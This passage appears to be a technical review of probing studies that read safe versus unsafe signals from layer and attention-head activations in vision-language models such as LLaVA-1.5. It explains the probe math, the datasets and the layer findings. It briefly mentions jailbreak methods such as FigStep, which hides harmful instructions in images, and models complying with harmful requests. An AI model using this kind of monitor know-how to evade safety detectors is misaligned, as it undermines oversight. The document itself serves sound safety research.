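# Probing layer and attention-head activations to separate safe from unsafe responses in vision-language models

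## What does a probe read inside a vision-language model?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Common open designs connect a vision encoder, which turns an image into vectors, to an existing text-only large language model. Developers train the language model to decline certain requests, but later training on images tends to weaken this behavior. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) gave 200 unsafe text prompts to the VLM LLaVA-1.5-7B and to Vicuna-7B, the language model it was built from. LLaVA complied with 26.5% of the prompts, while Vicuna complied with 9.5%.

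Researchers use probes to study what happens between a model's input and its answer. They run the model on examples with known labels, record its activations (the vectors it computes internally), and train a small separate classifier to predict the labels from those vectors alone, leaving the model unchanged. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method for image classifiers and compared probes to thermometers that measure temperature in many places at once.

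*Internal Activation Revision* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2025) plots VLM activations with t-SNE, a method that draws long vectors as points on a plane. Safe and unsafe examples were clearly separated as early as layer 9, which the paper takes as a hint that safety "might be a simpler or more shallow concept". How strong this hint is depends on what the vectors contain and on what "safe" and "unsafe" refer to.

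### From a photo and a question to vectors

Much of this research uses LLaVA-1.5-7B. The model is small and dated by the standards of late 2026, but its weights are public and its design is simple, and *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still tested it, along with two other models. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built it from a vision encoder (CLIP ViT-L/14), a small two-layer network called the projector, and a chat model (Vicuna v1.5). Vicuna v1.5 is a fine-tuned version of LLaMA-2-7B (*EntropyPrune*, 2026).

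Suppose a user uploads a photo of the bottles under a kitchen sink and asks which are safe to mix. The software crops or pads the photo to a square, depending on the implementation, and scales it to 336 by 336 pixels. The encoder divides the image into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, and computes one vector per patch. Information can pass between any two patches inside the encoder, so the vector for a bottle cap already contains some information about the shelf around it.

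The projector then converts each patch vector into 4,096 numbers, the length the language model uses for word vectors. The original LLaVA, in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), did this with a single matrix, $H_v = W Z_v$, where $Z_v$ holds the patch vectors and $H_v$ the converted ones. LLaVA-1.5 uses a two-layer network instead. The converted vectors are called visual tokens, though they don't correspond to words. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* that decoding them through the model's vocabulary gives nothing meaningful.

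A tokenizer splits the question into words and pieces of words, and a lookup table maps each one to a vector of 4,096 numbers. The language model receives the visual and text tokens as one sequence. For example, 576 visual tokens and 40 text tokens make a sequence of 616 positions.

From here the language model does the work. It holds more than 95% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's parameters, by Neo and colleagues' count. Every position has a running vector, the residual stream, and each of the 32 layers adds to it twice. Leaving out some detail, layer $l$ computes

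$$x'_l = x_l + \sum_{h=1}^{32} O_l^h\, a_l^h, \qquad a_l^h = \mathrm{Att}_l^h(x_l)$$

$$x_{l+1} = x'_l + \mathrm{MLP}_l(x'_l)$$

The first line describes the attention heads, 32 parallel units that move information between positions. Head $h$ combines information from its own position and earlier ones into a vector $a_l^h$ of 128 numbers. The matrix $O_l^h$ expands this vector back to 4,096 numbers, and the layer adds the result to the stream. The second line describes the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position separately and adds its own output. The equations omit the normalisation that LLaMA models apply to the input of each sub-layer (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023, *LLaMA*). Code usually concatenates the 32 head vectors and multiplies them by one large matrix, which gives the same result because the matrices $O_l^h$ are slices of the large one.

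Probing studies take their vectors from two places in this computation. The **layer activation** is $x_{l+1}$, the stream after the MLP adds its output. The **head activation** is $a_l^h$, the vector a head produces before the matrix $O_l^h$ expands it. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), a study of truthfulness in text-only models, probed heads at this point, and the VLM safety studies copied the choice. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and 4,096 dimensions (*ViCA*, 2026). Each head therefore has 4,096 / 32 = 128 dimensions, and probing every head means training 32 × 32 = 1,024 probes.

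Layer and head activations support different conclusions. A layer activation accumulates what earlier layers wrote, except for anything later layers erased. If a probe does well on layer 20, the useful computation may have happened at layer 5. A head activation holds only what one head gathered at one layer, although earlier layers had already changed the streams it read from.

LLaVA-1.5-13B has 40 layers of 40 heads, while Qwen2-VL-7B has 28 layers, and groups of its heads share keys and values. The number of visual tokens varies even more. InternVL3.5 merges each two-by-two block of tokens and passes 256 per image to the language model, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), while LLaVA-NeXT can pass 2,880, according to *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026). To compare layers across models, researchers divide a layer's index by the number of layers,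 so layer 16 of 32 and layer 14 of 28 both have a relative depth of 0.5. Many papers count layers from zero, so "layer 31" is the last layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B.

### What the probe computes

The standard probe is logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the activation $a$ by a weight, adds the products and a constant $b$, and squeezes the total into a probability:

$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \sigma(w \cdot a + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

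Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to fit the probabilities to the known labels as closely as possible. The probe classifies a response as unsafe when $w \cdot a + b$ is above zero, so its boundary is flat, which means a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in 128 or 4,096. Two classes are linearly separable if a flat boundary can separate every example of one class from every example of the other.

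A simpler readout needs no fitting of weights. The researcher averages the activations of each class and uses the vector from one average to the other as the direction:

$$\Delta = \mu_{\text{unsafe}} - \mu_{\text{safe}}, \qquad s(a) = \frac{(a - \mu)\cdot \Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all training activations. Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, use this difference in means with the opposite sign, so that high scores mean safe. The method does not adjust for how widely each coordinate varies, whereas logistic regression can give a noisy coordinate little weight. A few coordinates in the last layer of their models had very large variance, and the readout performed much worse there until they put all coordinates on a common scale.

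To illustrate both readouts, suppose an activation has only two numbers, and a probe trained on other data has weights (1, 1) and constant −4.5. The table gives the probe's scores for eight new examples. The last column gives the difference-in-means scores, with the averages computed from these same eight examples to keep the arithmetic short. The safe average is (2, 1.75) and the unsafe average is (3.5, 3.75), so $\Delta$ = (1.5, 2), which has length 2.5.

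| Example | Label | Activation | Probe score | Difference-in-means score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | safe | (1, 1) | −2.5 | −2.45 |
| B | safe | (2, 1) | −1.5 | −1.85 |
| C | safe | (1, 3) | −0.5 | −0.85 |
| D | safe | (4, 2) | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| E | unsafe | (2, 3) | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| F | unsafe | (3, 4) | 2.5 | 1.15 |
| G | unsafe | (4, 4) | 3.5 | 1.75 |
| H | unsafe | (5, 4) | 4.5 | 2.35 |

The probe gives G a 0.97 probability of being unsafe and E only 0.62. It misclassifies D and classifies the other seven correctly, for an accuracy of 87.5%.

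AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking instead. It is the share of all safe–unsafe pairs in which the unsafe example has the higher score, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUC of about 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Four safe and four unsafe examples make 16 pairs. Only one pair, E and D, is in the wrong order, so the AUC is 15/16, or about 0.94.

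Accuracy can change while the AUC stays the same. Changing the constant from −4.5 to −7.5 makes the probe miss E and F, which lowers accuracy to 75% but leaves the order of the scores, and hence the AUC, unchanged. The difference-in-means readout also has an AUC of 0.94, but a cut at zero misclassifies both D and E. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues warn that zero marks the centre of the training data and that the best boundary may lie elsewhere. Moving the cut to −0.5 corrects the error on E.

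Neither readout separates the eight points perfectly, but the points are linearly separable: $a_1 + 5a_2$ is 16 or less for every safe example and 17 or more for every unsafe one. Finding this boundary required the labels, however, and in high dimensions such a boundary often exists even for arbitrary labels. A flat boundary in $d$ dimensions can produce any labelling of $d + 1$ points, barring coincidences such as three points in a row. A probe on 4,096-dimensional layer activations can therefore separate 400 examples without error even if their labels were assigned by coin toss. Linear separability is meaningful only when the probe also succeeds on examples outside its training set. Alain and Bengio made the same point in 2016, noting that a probe with too many features may overfit, which makes its measurements meaningless.

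Some probes are nonlinear. Li and colleagues, in the VLM safety paper, trained their instruction classifiers as small neural networks with hidden layers of 128 and 32 units. On a 128-number head activation, such a network has about 20,700 adjustable parameters, against 129 for logistic regression. *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* (2024) also replaced linear probes with neural networks, because they can pick up patterns that a flat boundary misses. For example, if safe examples are at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and unsafe ones are at (0, 1) and (1, 0), a straight line can classify at most three of the four correctly. A tiny neural network can classify all four by computing the distance between the two coordinates, which is 0 for both safe points and 1 for both unsafe ones. High accuracy from a nonlinear probe therefore shows that the activation contains the distinction, but not that the distinction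 is linear.

A linear probe measures the form of the information more than its presence. No layer can add information about the input that the input did not contain, which is the starting point of Alain and Bengio's paper. Yet their probes' error in ResNet-50, an image classifier, fell from 99% at the input to 31% near the output, because the network rearranged the information into a form that a linear boundary could separate. In a small digit classifier, even untrained layers with random weights cut the error from 8% to 2%. When a paper reports that safe and unsafe inputs "become distinguishable" at some layer, this is best read as meaning that they become easy for that type of probe to tell apart.

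### Where the examples come from

Four datasets recur in these experiments.

*MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) has 1,680 questions in 13 scenarios, from illegal activity to health consultation. Each question has three images, giving 5,040 text–image pairs, all of them unsafe.

VLGuard, by Zong and colleagues, has 2,000 training images (977 harmful, 1,023 safe) and 1,000 test images. Each safe image comes with one safe and one unsafe instruction, while each harmful image comes with a single instruction. This gives three subsets, called Safe-Safe, Safe-Unsafe and Unsafe.

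In the probing papers, SafeBench is a set of 500 harmful instructions, in text-only and image form, on ten topics that OpenAI's and Meta's policies forbid. A different benchmark with the same name, *SafeBench* (2024), has 9,200 samples in 23 sub-categories.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is text only. It has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to "shoot" a photo, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast.

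Training a probe requires both safe and unsafe examples, but MM-SafetyBench has no safe ones. *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) added safe examples from another source, so it is unclear whether a probe trained on this data detects harmfulness or only which source an example came from.

### Whose safety does the label describe?

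Researchers apply the labels "safe" and "unsafe" to at least three different things, one of which is the instruction. Zheng and colleagues trained probes to tell malicious prompts from benign ones, regardless of how the model answered. Multi-Instruction, one of the set-ups in Li and colleagues' VLM paper, likewise contrasts 100 harmful instructions from VLGuard's Unsafe subset with 100 harmless ones from Safe-Safe.

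In other experiments, the label applies to the response. The same researchers' Multi-Response set-up took 200 harmful instructions from VLGuard and compared refusals with answers that supplied the harmful content. Every instruction was unsafe, so only the responses differed in safety. A probe for unsafe instructions can be of little use for detecting unsafe responses, and vice versa, because a model may well respond safely to an unsafe instruction. In their tests, unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B had an attack success rate of 70% on SafeBench, so about 30% of the unsafe instructions led to a response that counted as safe.

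Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues used a third label, the model's own verdict. They showed three VLMs image–prompt combinations, such as a picture of a power socket with the question "Can I plug my finger in here?", and asked them to classify each as safe or unsafe. They then compared the same readout scores with both the model's verdicts and the human annotations. On the examples where the image changed and the prompt stayed fixed, scores in later layers ranked the verdicts with an AUC of at least 0.94, but the AUC for the annotations levelled off between 0.75 and 0.82. When a model misclassified an example, the scores tended to match its verdict rather than the annotation. However, these verdicts are answers to a classification question, and a model that calls a request unsafe when asked may still comply with it in ordinary use.

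### Before the answer or after it

Each position in the language model attends only to itself and earlier positions, so a visual token contains no information about a question that comes after it, while the last token can attend to the whole sequence. The model also predicts the next word from the last token's final vector. Safety probes therefore usually read activations at a last token, although there are two candidates for that token.

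One position a probe can read is the last token of the prompt. Zheng and colleagues read head activations there, during the pass that produces the first word of the answer. Since the model hasn't written any of the answer yet, a probe at this position can classify the instruction or try to predict how the model will respond to it.

A probe can also read activations at the last token of a finished response. In their study of truthfulness, Li and colleagues joined each question to an answer from the dataset, rather than one generated by the model under study. They ran the pair through the model and recorded the head activations at the final token. The Multi-Response set-up for VLMs works the same way. The model takes in an image, an instruction and a complete answer, and the researcher records the activation at the end.

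When the labels describe responses, a probe's accuracy depends on which token position it reads. A refusal and a harmful answer to the same instruction about the same image have identical activations at the last prompt token, in every layer and head, because prompt tokens cannot attend to the response. A probe at that position must give both the same score, so its accuracy on a balanced set of such pairs is exactly 50%. At the end of the response, the activations differ because the wording differs, so a probe there may be detecting harmfulness or only the apology that often begins a refusal.

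In a VLM, a probe at the last prompt token can read information about the image only after attention has moved it there. Neo and colleagues blocked attention between chosen positions in LLaVA-1.5 and found that information about an object moves from the visual tokens to the last token in the middle to late layers. They tested object naming, and the information used for safety judgements may take another route. If the route is similar, an early-layer probe at the last prompt token would read mostly the text of the question and little of the image.

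## How early can a probe tell a safe response from an unsafe one?

The most direct test is in the appendix to Li and colleagues' VLM paper. They probed every attention head at the end of finished responses and found that average accuracy stayed above 90% from the sixth layer on. "Early" here refers to how many layers into the network a small classifier can sort safe responses from unsafe ones. The model has already processed the image, the instruction and the whole response when the probe is applied.

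### Three sets of contrasting examples

Li and colleagues wanted to steer VLMs toward safer answers by adding a vector to the models' activations. To compute the vector, they needed examples that differ in safety and in as little else as possible, so they built three sets of them.

| Set | Examples | Shared within a pair | Different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Instruction | 100 harmful and 100 harmless image–text instructions | No pairs | Image and instruction |
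| Text-Response | 200 harmful text instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer | Instruction | Response |
| Multi-Response | 200 harmful image–text instructions, each with a safe and an unsafe response | Image and instruction | Response |

Text-Response comes from Refusal, a collection of 418 unsafe text instructions that already have both a safe and an unsafe response. Multi-Response takes 100 instructions from VLGuard's Safe-Unsafe subset, where only the request is harmful, and 100 from its Unsafe subset, where the image is harmful.

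According to *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a report on a classifier for model outputs, a classifier can score well on typical response collections by judging the prompt and ignoring the answer. This does not work on Multi-Response, where every instruction appears once with each label, so neither the prompt nor the image indicates the label. Ruling out the image matters because VLGuard's image sources include hateful memes and photos of weapons.

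Li and colleagues give an example in which a user asks for a post, based on an image, that would incite violence. The safe response is an apology and refusal explaining that the image promotes violence, while the unsafe response is the requested post.

### What the head probes and the plots showed

Li and colleagues used safe and unsafe responses to image–text inputs, which matches the description of Multi-Response. They split the responses randomly 4:1, trained one probe per head, and drew a box plot of the accuracies in each layer. Accuracy was lower and varied more between heads in the lowest layers. From the sixth layer on, the variation shrank and the mean stayed above 90%. The appendix does not name the model, but the layer-by-layer analyses in the main text use LLaVA-1.5-7B, where layer 6 has a relative depth of 6/32, or about 0.19.

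The VLM experiment followed the design of a truthfulness study by Li and colleagues, but its results look very different. Li and colleagues found that many heads of LLaMA-7B did no better than chance, and the best one, in layer 14, reached 83.3% accuracy on held-out examples. In the VLM experiment, the average head beyond the first few layers scored higher than that best head. Safety may be much easier to detect than truth, or refusals and harmful answers may differ in more obvious ways than true and false answers do.

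The t-SNE plots in the same appendix show layer activations, rather than head activations, at layers 0, 4, 9, 14, 19 and 24. Li and colleagues report that positive and negative samples become easier to distinguish with depth, and are particularly distinct at layer 9, a relative depth of 0.28. Based on this, they suggest that safety might be "a simpler or more shallow concept".

The wording is tentative, and the evidence behind it is limited. No panel shows a layer between 4 and 9, so the groups could have separated at any layer in that range. This is compatible with the head probes' improvement by layer 6. "Simpler" implies a comparison, but the appendix has no matching plots for any other concept. Clarity is also a visual judgement, made on a type of plot that can distort distances between groups.

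It is also unclear whether the dots represent responses. Li and colleagues call them only positive and negative samples, a term that refers to instructions in one part of the paper and to all three contrast sets in another. The notation weakly suggests that they are instructions, because the plotted samples are numbered from 1 to $M$, the symbol for the dataset of safe and unsafe instructions, whereas the contrast sets have $2N$ samples. However, the plotted layers (4, 9, 14, 19 and 24) are also among those where they tested steering with the contrast sets. If the dots are instructions, the "shallow concept" remark concerns harmful requests, and only the head probes concern responses.

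### Is the 90% a held-out accuracy?

Li and colleagues describe the box plot as showing "probe training accuracy". This probably means accuracy on held-out examples, although the literal meaning is accuracy on the examples used to fit the probes. A 4:1 split has little purpose unless the smaller part is used for testing, and they explicitly report validation results for their instruction probes.

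The difference would be large. Multi-Response has 200 instructions with two responses each, or 400 responses, so a 4:1 split leaves 320 for training and 80 for testing. A linear probe on a head activation, with its 129 parameters, would still classify about 79% of the training examples correctly if their labels were coin tosses and the fit were by least squares:

$$h = \frac{129}{320} \approx 0.40, \qquad \text{training accuracy} \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{h}{1-h}}\right) \approx \Phi(0.82) \approx 0.79$$

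Here $h$ is the average weight of an example's own label in its fitted value, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The estimate assumes the activations have no special structure. If 90% were a training accuracy, the right baseline for a linear probe would be closer to 79% than to 50%.

The baseline could be higher still for a neural network. Li and colleagues used small networks as their instruction probes and trained them for ten epochs (passes through the data), but they don't state whether the response probes have the same form. Networks of that size have enough parameters to memorise 320 labels if trained for long enough. If the response probes were networks, high accuracy would also not establish that safe and unsafe responses are linearly separable.

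Suppose, then, that the figure is a held-out accuracy on 80 responses. The standard error at 90% is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{80}} = \sqrt{0.001125} \approx 0.034$$

or about 3.4 percentage points. A head that classifies 72 of the 80 responses correctly has a 95% interval of roughly 83% to 97%. Averaging over the 32 heads in a layer helps less than it might seem to, because every head faces the same 80 responses. The experiment can distinguish 90% from chance with ease, but it cannot rank layers or heads that differ by two or three points.

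Sampling error also accounts for some of the shrinking spread. With 80 test responses, the standard error is 5.1 points for a head with a true accuracy of 70%, but only 2.4 points for one at 95%. Scores would therefore scatter less in the later layers even if the heads within each layer were equally good. Li and colleagues concluded that the heads differ little in how well they detect safe responses, and then chose what share of a layer's heads to steer instead of picking individual heads. However, modest differences between heads could easily have gone unnoticed in a test this small.

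If the responses were split without regard to pairs, a test response would have its partner in the training set about 80% of the time (320/399). Such overlap usually inflates accuracy, but it is harmless here because the partner has the opposite label, so a probe that had memorised the instruction would lean toward the wrong answer.

### Refusal wording at the last token

A more serious problem is that the label may coincide with refusal. In the printed example, the safe response declines and the unsafe one complies. If the other pairs follow the same pattern, a probe that detects refusal but not harm would score 100%. *SafeSwitch* (2025), a study of text models, labels a similar contrast more literally, dividing responses to harmful inputs into "refused" and "complied". It fits a separate boundary between safe and unsafe queries.

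VLGuard gives some idea of what the refusals look like. Zong and colleagues had GPT-4V, a vision model from OpenAI, write one response per instruction. For harmful images, their prompt told it to reject the request and explain why in 100 to 200 words. The training responses were shorter, averaging 64 to 94 words depending on the type of harm. One opens "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request" and ends by warning that following unverified medical advice can lead to "dangerous health outcomes". The safe response in Li and colleagues' example opens with the same words.

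VLGuard has no harmful answers to these instructions, so the unsafe half of Multi-Response must come from elsewhere. Li and colleagues do not name the source. The two classes may therefore differ in author, length and style as well as in safety. If a model wrote the unsafe answers under a token limit, some may stop mid-sentence, and a full stop at the end would then help to identify the safe ones.

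Cues like these could produce the observed rise in accuracy without any concept of safety. In layer 0, a head at the last token computes a weighted average of vectors derived from single words. If most of the weight falls on nearby words, an apology 70 words back contributes almost nothing. A few layers later, the nearby positions contain information from further back, so a head can pick up the apology through them. Accuracy would then be low and uneven at first and high almost everywhere by layer 6. This is a conjecture, but it is consistent with the reported results.

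A simple check would be to run the trained probes on VLGuard's Safe-Safe subset, where GPT-4V gives helpful answers to harmless questions. A probe that detects harm should classify these answers as safe, while one that detects refusals should classify them as unsafe because they comply. Li and colleagues report neither this test nor a comparison with a classifier that uses only the response text.

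### Later probes on responses

Several later studies have also probed responses, mostly in text-only models. In *TRACE*, the closest in method, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained logistic-regression probes on layer activations at the final response token. They tested nearly every layer of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and InternLM3-8B, using responses each model had written itself. Their datasets were much larger, with 3,084 to 3,970 responses per class, and they measured held-out accuracy by five-fold cross-validation.

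Accuracy peaked at layer 20 for Qwen (83.4%), layer 14 for Llama (84.0%) and layer 34 for InternLM (86.2%). These layers are well above layer 6, but the distinction may first appear before accuracy peaks. On a second dataset, accuracy at the same layers was 83.7% for Qwen, 91.4% for Llama and 91.2% for InternLM.

Even the best layers fell short of 90% on the first dataset, which had at least 15 times as much data as Multi-Response. The most likely reason is the mix of responses in the safe class. Garg and colleagues balanced their pool among harmful responses, refusals and other safe responses, so the safe examples should have included many ordinary answers that a refusal detector would misclassify. Accuracy was lower even though they kept only one response per prompt, which meant the probes could have used the prompt as a clue. The comparison is loose, since the models, inputs and probed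 activations all differ. An automatic labeller also introduced some errors into their data, while the labels in Multi-Response follow from how the pairs were built.

*Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a weaker result for VLMs. In the study, five VLMs answered unsafe image–text prompts, and another model labeled the answers as harmful or benign. One baseline was a small neural network applied to the last token's activation at a middle layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful answers caught, was 0.717 on prompts from MM-SafetyBench and 0.761 on prompts from FigStep, an attack that hides the harmful instruction in an image of text.

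Those scores sound respectable until one works out what a detector would get by flagging everything. Of the 200 test answers in each set, 110 and 119 were harmful. Flagging all 200 catches every harmful answer and raises 90 and 81 false alarms:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 110}{2 \times 110 + 90} \approx 0.710, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times 119}{2 \times 119 + 81} \approx 0.746$$

The last-token probe barely improved on this. RoBERTa, a small language model that was given only the text of the answers, scored higher, at 0.766 and 0.788. Kelp, the researchers' own detector, follows activations through the whole response and reached 0.809 and 0.827.

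However, this is poor evidence that the last token lacks the information. The researchers trained the probe for one epoch and Kelp for ten. The same type of probe scored only 0.241 on answers from the text model Qwen3-8B, while Garg and colleagues' linear probes reached 83.4% accuracy on a balanced set from the same source. Poor training probably explains much of the gap. But on these answers, RoBERTa used only the text and still beat a probe with access to the model's activations, so a text-only comparison is necessary.

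*When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) examined the layers of three VLMs instructed to be cautious. The researchers projected activations onto a refusal direction and compared cases where the model answered with cases where it abstained. In Qwen3-VL, the two groups diverged from the middle layers onward. The separation was similar but weaker in LLaVA-v1.6, and in Phi-3-Vision the groups largely overlapped throughout. Projecting onto one chosen direction can miss differences that a trained probe would find, so the information may still be present in Phi-3-Vision. The overlap nevertheless makes it risky to generalise from one LLaVA model to VLMs as a class.

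### Reading a response before it ends

All the last-token experiments rest on the assumption that the end of a response is a good place to measure its safety. In the Kelp paper, Li and colleagues doubt this because, according to earlier work they cite, surface wording or a safe closing remark often dominates the last token's activation. A harmful answer that ends with a disclaimer could then look safe, and a refusal that ends with a warning would be especially easy to recognise.

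Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, compared the end of a response with earlier points. Their method, SafeProbing, uses no classifier on activations. It appends "Note that this is" to the text so far and measures how readily the model would continue with "illegal and unethical":

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log P(d_i \mid \text{prompt, response so far, "Note that this is"}, d_{<i})$$

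Here $d_1, \dots, d_k$ are the tokens of "illegal and unethical". A low loss means the model assigns the phrase a high probability as a continuation. Zhao and colleagues measured this loss in unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, a text model. The losses for harmful and benign responses overlapped when measured at the end of each response, but overlapped much less when they took the lowest loss at any point during the response. Part of this improvement may come from response length, since a minimum over more points tends to be lower. Because the measure uses the output of the whole network, it cannot show at which layer the distinction arises.

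Detectors built for real use also avoid relying on a single token. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes linear probes that average their scores over a window of consecutive tokens during training, because one token with an unusually high score could otherwise flag a harmless response.

How early a response becomes recognizably unsafe depends on what counts as harmful. *HaloGuard 2.0* describes nearly all harmful responses in typical collections as harmful from the first token. In the Kelp study, a language model searched for the first harmful word and found it within the first ten tokens in only 1.25% of cases. The two findings may be compatible, because an opening such as "Sure, here are the steps" signals compliance with a harmful request without containing a harmful word.

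A probe can detect that agreement almost immediately. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) describes probes on the first few response tokens, meant to stop an answer before the harmful part appears. The best layer ranged from 1 to 17. Layer 1 activations contain little beyond the words themselves, so where that layer did best, the opening words probably supplied most of the signal.

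## At which layers do other studies find the distinction?

Most studies that compare layers find the distinction between safe and unsafe clearest near the middle of the network, later than layers 6 and 9 of 32, which Li and colleagues reported for LLaVA-1.5-7B. However, one study finds the largest difference in the early language layers, and another finds little difference at any layer when only the image is dangerous. Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers labelled and how they measured the distinction.

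### Peaks in the middle layers

Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models*, compared 500 attack prompts with 500 ordinary ones in LLaVA-OneVision-8B, so their labels describe the prompts rather than the model's responses. The attack prompts came from JailBreakV, a benchmark of prompts that try to make VLMs answer harmful requests, and the ordinary ones came from MM-Vet, a test of general visual skills.

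The researchers reduced each layer's activations to fewer dimensions and then applied three measures of how well the two groups separate. They don't specify the token position. They also name the measures without giving formulas, so the definitions below are the usual ones.

The **silhouette coefficient** compares an example's distance to its own class with its distance to the other class:

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

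Here $a_i$ is the average distance from example $i$ to the rest of its class, and $b_i$ is its average distance to the other class. If $a_i$ is 2 and $b_i$ is 5, the coefficient is (5 − 2)/5, or 0.6. The average over all examples lies between −1 and 1, and it is close to 0 when the classes overlap.

**Class separation** usually means the distance between the class averages divided by the typical spread within a class:

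$$\text{separation} = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{unsafe}} - \mu_{\text{safe}} \rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}(r_{\text{unsafe}} + r_{\text{safe}})}$$

where $r$ is the average distance from a class's examples to its own average. Versions of this measure differ in how they define the spread.

The **Mahalanobis distance** also compares the class averages, but it adjusts for the spread in each direction separately:

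$$D = \sqrt{(\mu_{\text{unsafe}} - \mu_{\text{safe}})^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (\mu_{\text{unsafe}} - \mu_{\text{safe}})}$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ is the covariance within the classes. A small gap between the classes gives a large Mahalanobis distance if examples of the same class hardly vary in the direction of the gap. If the two classes form long parallel stripes, for example, the silhouette coefficient is near 0 because two points in the same stripe are often further apart than the stripes themselves. But the Mahalanobis distance is large because the stripes are narrow in the direction that separates them.

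All three measures began to rise around layer 16, peaked at layer 17 and then declined. Layer 17 is about halfway through the network, judging by layer ranges elsewhere in the paper that run up to 35. When Fu and colleagues disabled groups of layers, the attack success rate rose most for layers 16 to 18.

The study suggests that the measures fall after layer 17 because deeper layers mix safety with other information about the task. It did not test this, and the dimension reduction could also explain the fall. Principal component analysis, a common method, keeps the directions in which activations vary most. If activations in later layers vary mainly for reasons unrelated to safety, this kind of method discards part of the distinction. All three measures would then fall, even if a linear probe on the full activations did as well as it did at earlier layers.

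Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues found a related effect. Their readout at the last layer needed all coordinates on a common scale. Without this scaling, its AUC there was only 0.68 to 0.89 on pairs that differed in the image. Scaling made almost no difference at the layers where the verdict had just become readable. The decline at the end of the network in their study came from the measure, not from a loss of information.

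Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation*, report a similar rise and fall in MiniGPT-v2-7B, which has a LLaMA-2-7B language model. They used t-SNE to plot last-token activations for harmful inputs from MM-SafetyBench, VLGuard and FigStep and ordinary questions from three other datasets. The groups overlapped in early layers, separated most clearly around layer 15 and mixed again in deeper layers. The plots cover only layers 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 31, so the best layer could lie anywhere between 10 and 20.

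Even so, the paper argues that safety perception comes early. It looks for safety perception in layers where removing a few attention heads makes the model stop refusing, rather than in layers where the distinction is readable. It treats the separation at layer 15 as a sign of "semantic understanding", which it says comes later.

The layers used in the paper's defence method don't fit this order well. The method feeds information from a layer with good semantic understanding back into an earlier safety layer. Wang and colleagues chose layer 15 as the semantic layer and layer 13 as the safety layer for MiniGPT-v2 and LLaVA-1.5-7B, and layers 18 and 17 for Qwen-VL-7B. Layer 13 of 32 has a relative depth of 0.41, so even the safety layer is close to the middle. The paper gives more evidence that a probe could read the distinction in the middle layers than in the early ones.

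Text-only models show a peak in the middle too. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, trained a linear probe on every layer of Qwen3-4B. Their data came from seven benchmarks of harmful and harmless text, some containing prompts and others responses. They averaged the activations over all $T$ tokens of a text:

$$\bar{x}_l = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} x_{l,t}$$

The best single-layer probes were in the middle layers and reached an average macro F1 of about 79%, higher than the probe on the last layer. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for harmful text and the F1 for harmless text, which makes it harder to inflate than ordinary F1. On a balanced dataset, a detector that flags everything has an F1 of 67% for harmful text and 0% for harmless text, so its macro F1 is only 33%.

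A classifier that combined selected coordinates from all layers reached 86.7%. This suggests that different layers contain partly different information about safety, and that no single layer holds all of it. However, the combined classifier was a neural network while the single-layer probes were linear, so some of the gain may come from the neural network's greater flexibility.

### Angles that shrink with depth

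Karamat, Hassan and Chamon (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models*, found the opposite trend in language layers. They ran 100 safe and 100 unsafe inputs through Qwen3-VL-4B and InternVL2.5-4B and pooled each layer's activations into one vector per input. For a pair of inputs $a$ and $b$, they then computed the angle between the two vectors in degrees:

$$\theta_l(a,b) = \frac{180}{\pi} \arccos\!\left( \frac{h_l(a) \cdot h_l(b)}{\lVert h_l(a) \rVert\, \lVert h_l(b) \rVert} \right)$$

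Any two inputs differ to some extent, so the angle between a safe and an unsafe input is uninformative by itself. The researchers subtracted the average angle between inputs of the same class:

$$d_l^{SU-SS} = \mathbb{E}[\theta_l(S,U)] - \mathbb{E}[\theta_l(S,S)], \qquad d_l^{SU-UU} = \mathbb{E}[\theta_l(S,U)] - \mathbb{E}[\theta_l(U,U)]$$

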